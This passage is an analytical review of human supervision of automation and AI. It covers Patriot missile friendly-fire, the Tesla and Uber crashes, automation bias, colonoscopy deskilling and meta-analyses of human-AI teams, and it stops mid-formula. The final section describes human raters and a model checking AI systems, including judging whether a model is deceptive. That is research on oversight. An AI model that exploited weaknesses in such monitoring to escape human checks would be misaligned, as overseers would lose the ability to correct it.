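Two of these replies are easier to make than they look, because they target claims that few supporters of automation would defend. One claim is that a machine can work everywhere, but a system can be fully automatic within its operating domain without being autonomous in this demanding sense. The other claim depends on the word "always". The myth about working together matters most, because an engineer could easily believe it and Johnson's main positive idea answers it.

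### Observable, predictable, directable

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe two kinds of interdependence, the ways in which people and machines doing a job together rely on each other. Hard interdependence exists when one party cannot do its part alone, as when a robot needs help with a load too heavy for it. Soft interdependence exists when both could manage alone but do better with help, such as a warning or a report that one of them is running late. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence.

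To work with people in this way, a machine needs three properties:

- **Observable:** people can see its state and what it knows about the task.
- **Predictable:** people can foresee what it will do well enough to plan around it.
- **Directable:** people can change what it does.

The properties should apply in both directions, so the machine also has to take account of what people are doing and be able to influence them, for instance by warning them.

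Johnson and Vera illustrate all three with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original bumped around at random. A later model maps the room, shows the owner which areas it has cleaned, estimates how long the job will take and lets the owner schedule it. Johnson and Vera see a general pattern in which engineers aim for full automation and end up with collaboration. But nobody approves the Roomba's route, so while it cleans it is as fully automated as before. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that a fully automated machine still needs a good interface.

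A better example is the planning software that NASA Ames gave the engineers of a Mars rover mission in 2002. It arranged a day's activities, typically 500 to 700 of them, at the press of a button. The plans were optimal in theory, but the software moved everything around, so people could hardly check or change the result, and the engineers called it "the blender". At their request, the designers added a way to pin activities in place, but after watching the engineers work, they realised that pinning was not the right solution. They then changed the algorithm itself, so that it improved the plan while disturbing the engineers' own arrangement as little as possible. Planning became much faster, and later Mars missions and the International Space Station used the tool.

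Johnson goes further in slides also titled *Coactive Design*, saying that the more competent a machine is, the more collaborative skill it needs. This is doubtful as a general rule, since automatic gearboxes have improved over decades and now require less from drivers.

### The robot competition

Johnson's team at IHMC tested its method in 2013 in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross mud and debris, drive a car, and attach a hose and open a valve. DARPA limited how much data could pass between operator and robot to encourage autonomy, and also imposed a half-second delay. Johnson's team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay closely involved.

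The team divided each task into small steps and asked, for each step, how well the robot and the operator could do it and how each could help the other. Because of the delay, the robot had to keep its own balance. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not write software for that. Neither could place the robot's hand reliably, so the team let both do it.

Johnson and colleagues' first script automatically replayed a recording of a successful grasp of the hose. It often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Next they let the operator watch the script step by step, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 scripts during the five hose runs. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team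 recovered from all eight failures.

IHMC won with 52 of 60 possible points, against 39 for the runner-up, although both teams' robots fell 12 times. The win is weak evidence against full automation, because the other teams had operators too and may have had worse software for walking or driving. The three versions of the script are a better comparison, because the robot, the task and the team stayed the same, but the team reports no failure counts for the earlier two.

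Many of the team's choices depended on the technology of the time. A modern vision system might find the hose as easily as a person does, in which case the team would give that step to the robot. The team would still decide by asking who can do each step and who can help.

### The Patriot missile system

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, so by the scale's definitions Patriot was never fully automated.

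Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much more likely to misidentify a target. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the other mode, and the Army came to trust the automatic one after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. It then cut crews' training and gave the job to less experienced soldiers.

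Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) report in *Myths of Automation, Part 2* that American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in 2003, and that three crew members died. Patriot classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radar.

Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before anything fired. Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but the units were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired at once. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's sensor found a US Navy F-18.

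This was over-trust, since Patriot was free to fire in situations that it often got wrong. Tests since the 1980s had shown that it misclassified targets. It was also hard to direct, because the automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence a decision. The officer who gave the order either did not know or did not remember what the order would set off.

The second shooting is also evidence that keeping a person involved doesn't always help. Commanders had put a person back into the decision without making clear what that person's order would do, and the order caused the launch. Afterwards the Air Force insisted on approving every shot. That is often too slow for ballistic missiles, so over-trust in Patriot gave way to under-reliance.

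Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw blame the Army's training, staffing and command culture rather than the crews, who did what their superiors had taught them. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An advocate of automation could answer that software that recognised both aircraft correctly would have saved them, whatever the crew knew. This case doesn't show which remedy would have worked better. Hawley himself wants a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, because they would overwhelm human operators.

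### Where machines may work alone

Hawley describes today's systems as stuck on a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to run alone and too automated for people to supervise well. Johnson wants to solve this through better teamwork, but another option is to automate fully. In his talk *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), the design researcher Don Norman welcomes completely automated cars and expects them to reduce deaths dramatically. He sees the danger in the transition, while drivers must supervise cars that mostly drive themselves. Norman is a leading advocate of human-centred design, so that approach does not rule out replacing the driver.

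Bradshaw and colleagues similarly concede that there is a good case for minimal human involvement in some factory jobs, and they describe NASA software for distant spacecraft that had to work alone because signals from Earth took too long. But they add that almost all the most challenging uses of such systems, including military drones, Mars rovers and disaster robots, had needed human experts in crucial roles.

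This part of their case depends heavily on the state of technology. They wrote in 2013 that even the brightest machines would remain limited in their generality for the foreseeable future, and general-purpose AI models have since made that much less convincing. Johnson and Vera's 2019 comparison of car makers is no more convincing. They thought it significant that Tesla, which kept the driver involved, had sold cars for years while Waymo had no commercial product, but this was evidence of which approach reached the market first, not of which was safer.

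### Tools or teammates?

Johnson and colleagues, like Shneiderman, want people to stay involved, but unlike him they want robots to be less like "teleoperated tools" and more like "interdependent teammates". Shneiderman, as quoted in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, wants designers to talk about "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices" instead of teammates.

Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" blurs who is responsible, misleads users about what the machine can do, and encourages designers to imitate people when they should use what computers do differently. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, a review of the dispute, McCarthy (2024) quotes another supporter of this view, who says that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration".

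Critics reply that Shneiderman wrongly assumes a teammate of humans must be like a human teammate. A search dog is part of a rescue team, though nobody expects it to reason like a person or share the blame. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of the US National Academies defended teaming with the same comparison. It noted that armies have long worked with animals and denied that calling an AI system a teammate gives it equal authority or responsibility. The committee did not count a soldier's gun or map as a teammate, because teammates have to depend on one another and act with some autonomy. Critics also say that Shneiderman's favourite examples, such as cameras and satellite navigation, are too simple to show how people should work with AI on complex tasks.

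The choice between "tool" and "teammate" matters most for whether a machine should keep track of its user. A good tool shows its state and does what its user tells it. A teammate in Johnson's sense also tracks what the person is doing and may warn them, make suggestions or adapt. That could prevent errors, as a warning before the second Patriot launch might have. But a machine that acts on guesses about its user is harder to predict, and predictability is one of Johnson's requirements.

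In practice the two sides build similar things. Shneiderman's formula for using a supertool is "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". IHMC's robot interface fits this formula. Before the real arm moved, the interface showed the operator a virtual one, coloured green if the position was possible and red if not. Shneiderman could also call the improved Mars planner an excellent tool.

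They also agree that humans should be in charge. The National Academies committee says that researchers generally accept human leadership of such teams, citing Shneiderman among others. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) proposes human-controlled AI as the goal for both sides and says that people should not have to adapt to non-human teammates. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) allows AI to be both tool and teammate, as long as it does not take control.

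McCarthy prefers to study how well people and machines perform together, whatever the machine is called, though he also finds the teammate idea persuasive. He adds that people are polite even to very simple computers and readily credit machines with minds and intentions. If so, calling a system a tool may not stop its users from treating it as a colleague, and designers on both sides have to plan for that.

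Cohen, Grosz and colleagues (2019), who also support teamwork, complained in *The Case for Teamwork* that they and many others had been making Johnson and Vera's case for three decades. Their letter, sent to the magazine that had published Johnson and Vera's article, listed theories and computer models going back to 1988. Johnson and Vera replied that they had never claimed to be first and were writing for the engineers and AI researchers who "still do not get it".

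The letter raises the question of why thirty years of advice had so little effect, though it does not weaken any of Johnson's arguments. Johnson and Vera blame neglect. Another possible explanation is that designing for teamwork is often not worth the effort. Cases such as Patriot and the littoral combat ship cannot rule this out, because nobody counts the times when engineers ignored teamwork and nothing went wrong.

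## Why do people fail as supervisors of automation, and can design correct it?

The Patriot crews supervised a system that seemed to work, so the Army cut their training. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem twenty years before the 2003 shootings, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She used "irony" for a measure that has the opposite result from the one people expect. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable and inefficient. They then leave the operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Meanwhile, the operators lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

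### The job that remains

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants. The operator of an automated plant has to monitor the system and, when it is not working, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make a few well-timed adjustments that move it smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore control the plant like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual.

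Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In manually run plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Companies install a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, so a person can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

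She still thought some responses had to be automated, such as those to dangerous failures that develop within seconds. If engineers cannot make such a response reliable, she wrote, they should not build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. Where people do have to step in, the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. An organisation that automates to save on staff may lose part of the saving to long training, as the Navy did with its littoral combat ship crews.

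Her paper is an argument based on other people's experiments, many of them small. Its claims about attention, accepting a computer's answers and losing skill need separate evidence.

### Attention fades when failures are rare

Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, in which people watched for small, rare signals. She concluded from such studies that even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

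Later research found that the system's reliability matters too. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises research in which people neglected automation in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation, and were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed.

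Suppose a car's software makes ten dangerous errors in a million miles and the driver catches eight, leaving two uncorrected. An update halves the errors to five, but the driver has grown used to a car that behaves well and now catches only two. Three errors go uncorrected, so the update has made the car less safe. A second update that cut the errors to one would make the car safer than it was at the start, even if the driver caught nothing. Fading attention is therefore most dangerous in the middle ground that Hawley described.

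### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect people who are alert and examining the case directly.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which the same clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI made them faster and more accurate overall. But nearly half of the errors they made with the AI were associated with automation bias, and clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to it. In interviews, they denied that the AI had misled them.

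The figure of nearly half is a share of the errors that remained. Because accuracy rose overall, the AI must have prevented more errors than it caused, but the figure suggests how much more the clinicians could have gained by recognising its bad advice. Their denials are a problem for any remedy that consists of warning people, since people who are sure they are immune are likely to ignore the warning.

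The same review reports a similar pattern among people reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Correct automated diagnoses helped them, but a flawed system made them significantly less accurate.

### Colonoscopists without their AI

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

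*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The AI then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

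| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the result a surprise and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025, in *Fortune*).

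After the AI was introduced, doctors did better with it than without it, but no better than they had done before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because AI has already made the doctors in their comparison groups worse.

This was an observational study, however, and nobody chose at random which doctors would be exposed to AI. Other things changed at the same time:

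- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.
- The patients were different. They were slightly younger in the second period, and for more than a third of all patients the reason for the examination was unknown.
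- Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

The researchers counted adenomas of all sizes. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which are the more dangerous ones, hardly changed.

It is also doubtful that the doctors lost a skill. They had been practising medicine for 27 years on average, and the researchers argue that the skills of people this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months. The researchers use this point to rule out other explanations, but it counts against their own too. The doctors also kept practising, doing nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI. A change of habit is a better explanation. In an earlier experiment that the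 researchers cite, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. Doctors who had learned to search less carefully with AI might go on doing so without it. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

### The Tesla in Florida

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under the side of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, which is level 2 automation and requires the driver to watch the road throughout.

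According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed the car's system to recognise crossing traffic, so it neither warned the driver nor braked before the car hit a crossing truck at 74 miles per hour.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the Tesla detected its driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and sounded a chime six times, and he always responded before the second, louder chime. His last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash. Either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the crash. The investigators could not find out why the Tesla driver was not paying attention.

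Investigators named two probable causes of the crash: the truck driver failed to give way, and the car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. They also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system where he should not have. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps. The car could identify the type of road from its map data, but Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on elsewhere too.

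The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, examined the same car and found no defect in its crash avoidance system. None of the manufacturers it asked had designed automatic brakes for crossing traffic by 2016. Both agencies can be right. The system was reliable in the sense that it did what its designers intended, but the designers assumed the driver would be paying attention.

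In March 2019 another Tesla hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Tesla had tightened its warnings by then. The tighter warnings did not end such accidents, but one more crash does not show whether they reduced the rate.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

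On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's own experimental driving system, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and a camera that filmed the employee.

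| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 miles per hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The software plots a course around an unknown object partly in the lane | Still looking down |
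| 1.2 | The software finds a bicycle directly ahead and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software starts to plan a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still moving at 39 miles per hour | Turns the steering wheel |

The software could not predict the woman's path because each new classification erased the record of her earlier movements. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

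Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the operator time to deal with the hazard, but the car did not signal to her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not to make an unavoidable one less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency brakes in case their radar interfered with Uber's equipment.

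The operator streamed a video on her phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The company recorded its operators on video, but supervisors rarely watched the footage.

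The NTSB accepts that people are very bad at monitoring automation, yet it made the operator's failure to monitor the main cause of the crash. Visual Expert, a website on human perception, calls this verdict "highly surprising". One answer is that watching a video is a choice, unlike slowly losing concentration. The NTSB calls it deliberate but also describes such distraction as a typical effect of complacency. The order of blame hardly matters for preventing the next crash, because a more conscientious operator would have had the same tedious job.

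### Remove the supervisor or redesign the job?

Supporters of full automation can argue from the two crashes that if people cannot supervise these cars, engineers should build cars that don't need supervision. Uber's car detected the woman more than five seconds before it hit her, and better software with full control of the brakes could have saved her without anyone at the wheel.

Supporters of human control can cite the same facts. Both drivers had time to act, but Tesla let its driver ignore the road for minutes, and Uber gave its operator no warning until it was too late. A better-designed job might have kept them attentive, just as better information might have helped the 737 MAX pilots.

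Neither crash settles the matter, because nobody tried either solution. Removing the driver from that Tesla would have made it more dangerous, because it could not recognise crossing traffic. Supporters of full automation propose building a different car, and they have to show that it is good enough.

As with airline pilots, the answer depends on how many accidents supervisors prevent as well as how many they cause. To compare the two, researchers would need accident rates for three arrangements on the same roads and in the same weather: automation alone, automation with an ordinary supervisor, and automation with a supervisor in a redesigned job. The supervisors in the study should be as bored and distractible as those on real roads.

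Much of this information was missing after the Williston crash. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers report crashes along with the miles driven under automation, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without the miles. If a redesigned job did better than the automation alone, that would be a reason to keep the supervisor, provided the gain justified the cost, while the opposite result would be a reason to remove them. If all three did badly, the system should not be in use, following Bainbridge's advice on dangerous plants.

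### Watching the supervisor

Remedies for human error can fail in the same way as automation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design. These remedies should therefore be judged more by their measured effects than by the intentions behind them.

Driver monitoring is the most direct remedy for fading attention. The Tesla checked for force on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass the check with a touch while looking elsewhere. Above 45 miles per hour, it waited one to five minutes before the first warning. After the crash, Tesla shortened this to two or three minutes, and drivers warned on three separate occasions lost automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car. The Williston driver received seven warnings, so the new rule would probably have locked him out.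 A European regulation was stricter still, requiring a warning after 15 seconds with no hands on the wheel and a shutdown after a minute.

Cameras that follow the driver's head or eyes are a better measure of attention, because driving is mostly a visual task. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor. The NTSB welcomed this but gave no figures on whether operators became more attentive. A camera can also miss the kind of inattention Bainbridge described, since a person can look at the road without taking it in.

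Uber also put a second person back in every car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. That is still eight times Bainbridge's half hour, though there is more to watch on a city street than on a dial. Supervision of this kind is expensive, and a taxi company that had to pay two people to supervise each car would be better off with one ordinary driver.

### Judging before seeing the answer

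A clinician can guard against automation bias by recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The clinician then has an independent opinion to compare with the AI's and keeps practising diagnosis.

Evidence on such remedies is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The interventions improved this in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies already used a multi-step procedure, such as asking people for a decision, showing them the advice and letting them decide again. People still relied on AI badly in many of these studies, so asking for a judgement first is evidently not enough. But the experiments used the procedure mainly to measure reliance, so they are a poor test of it as a remedy.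 Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, who may respond differently from radiologists or pilots.

The drawback is easier to predict. A radiologist who reads the whole scan before seeing the AI's assessment saves no time, and saving time is often why a hospital bought the software. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Janhonen and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to see verification as pointless rubber-stamping and that constant alerts tire them out.

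Two alternatives take less effort. The 2023 diagnosis study reported fewer errors when the AI's advice was suppressed, though this works only if someone can tell which advice to hold back. The electrocardiogram paper suggested showing several possible diagnoses, so that the person reading the electrocardiogram still has to choose.

### Practice without the aid

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if managers won't accept that, practise on a simulator. After the colonoscopy study, experts also called for regular practice without AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

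The study gives little support to AI-free days as a remedy. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, and they did worse in those than they had before. They might have declined even further without the AI-free days, but the study had no group of doctors who always used AI, so nobody can tell. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, and a trial that gave doctors different amounts of unaided work would answer the question.

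Practising without AI on real patients can also mean missing more adenomas. In the Polish centres, doctors found them in about three fewer patients per hundred on AI-free days than on AI days. Training on simulators avoids that risk, but only an expensive, realistic simulator can teach fast reactions, and nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge therefore thought that emergency training should teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

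### Limits that do not depend on attention

Designers can also stop a dangerous action whether or not anyone is watching. Uber's driving system would start only on roads that the company had mapped. The NTSB wanted the makers of level 2 cars to restrict their systems in the same way, to the conditions they were designed for. In 2017 Tesla drivers could still turn on Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Such a restriction might have saved the Williston driver, but it would annoy owners who had paid for the feature and could not use it on their commute. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the Uber car was on an approved road.

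The evidence for emergency braking is better. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, re-created the Tempe crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo of the same model as the Uber car, with its built-in emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or slowed down greatly before hitting it. In separate European tests, a sister model avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds of up to 37 miles per hour, slower than the Uber car was going.

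After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar so that the Volvo's emergency brakes could stay on. It also gradually removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision. Such a system sometimes brakes unnecessarily, which the delay was meant to prevent.

This remedy follows Bainbridge's rule for failures that develop within seconds by giving one narrow job to a machine and leaving the rest of the driving unchanged. It does not make anyone a better supervisor. A test with a dummy measures only the car's performance, but drivers who expect the brakes to save them may look away more often, so only crash rates on real roads can show how much of the benefit remains.

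## Do people and AI together make fewer errors than AI alone?

After the Williston crash, nobody could compare the accident rate of a Tesla driving itself with that of the same car under a better supervisor. Such comparisons are easier in a laboratory, where people, an AI system, and people helped by the AI can all answer the same questions. Researchers have run well over a hundred such experiments.

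People with AI help may make fewer errors than people alone but still more than AI alone. Complementarity is a more demanding result, in which people and AI together do better than either does alone. A hospital that will keep its radiologists regardless mainly wants to know whether AI helps them, but a designer deciding whether to keep a person at all needs to compare the team with AI alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

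Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes.

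| People and AI together, compared with | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the stronger of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was stronger.

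Vaccaro and colleagues show how results can differ by task, using experiments by one research team that kept the same design, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

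In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and for hotel reviews that was usually the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. This fits both examples, but it is a hypothesis they did not test.

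The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better (+0.19), though that average rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor stating its confidence made a clear difference, although researchers had studied both extensively.

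The averages are a poor guide to any particular job, because almost all of the variation between results (97.7%) reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combination does, because when people and AI score about the same alone, luck partly decides which score is higher, and the combination is then compared with that one. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone.

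### The same question with newer AI

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of these experiments used simple classifiers from before today's large models. The original team has since addressed this objection in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which repeats the work for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

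People with generative AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever did better, the person alone or the AI alone (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss is based on far fewer experiments than the estimate of the gain. Most researchers in this field still don't test the AI alone, so their experiments can't show whether the person is needed.

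A model from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage of the automated review. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on which papers to consider and found no wrong figures in the extracted data. The team's own checks were just as small, so some errors probably remain.

In the experiments, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a job than when both worked on all of it, a difference especially relevant to Shneiderman and Johnson. In 2024 only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The 2026 evidence is stronger but still only an association, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

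### Feedback and explanations

Berger, Burton and colleagues, a group led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, blame the poor results partly on how researchers run the experiments. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, revised August 2026), they reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants had almost no way to find out when the AI was wrong.

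Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants this feedback. Berger and colleagues compared those ten with the rest, again measuring people and AI together against the better of the two alone.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Estimate (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
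| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. Three of the four intervals include zero. The exception is explanations without feedback, where people and AI together clearly did worse than AI alone.

That result makes sense, because an AI system can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. People who learn the correct answer after each question can gradually work out which explanations to believe. Without that feedback, they can only judge how convincing the explanations sound. When there were no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

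The estimated gain from adding feedback to explanations is large (0.60), but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. The estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The gain could reflect easier tasks or more motivated participants in the studies with feedback. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding other study features to their model one at a time, and the effect kept the same direction in all 12 models. They still describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

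Even if they are right, the remedy suits some jobs better than others. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but a radiologist who clears a woman's scan may not hear of a missed tumour for two years, or ever.

### The arithmetic of complementarity

Averages cannot explain why a combination succeeds or fails. For that, researchers need to know which cases each side gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities:

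- **Opportunity** is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong.
- **Risk** is the share of cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right.

They measured both on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of checking AI systems, such as whether a robot's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. Three paid online raters answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The raters' results can be compared with those of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

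| | Claude Sonnet right | Claude Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Suppose a system starts with Claude Sonnet's answers and hands some cases to people. Where both sides are right or both are wrong, the handover changes nothing. The system gains a correct answer for every opportunity case it hands over and loses one for every risk case:

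accuracy = 65.3% + opportunity cases handed over − risk cases handed over

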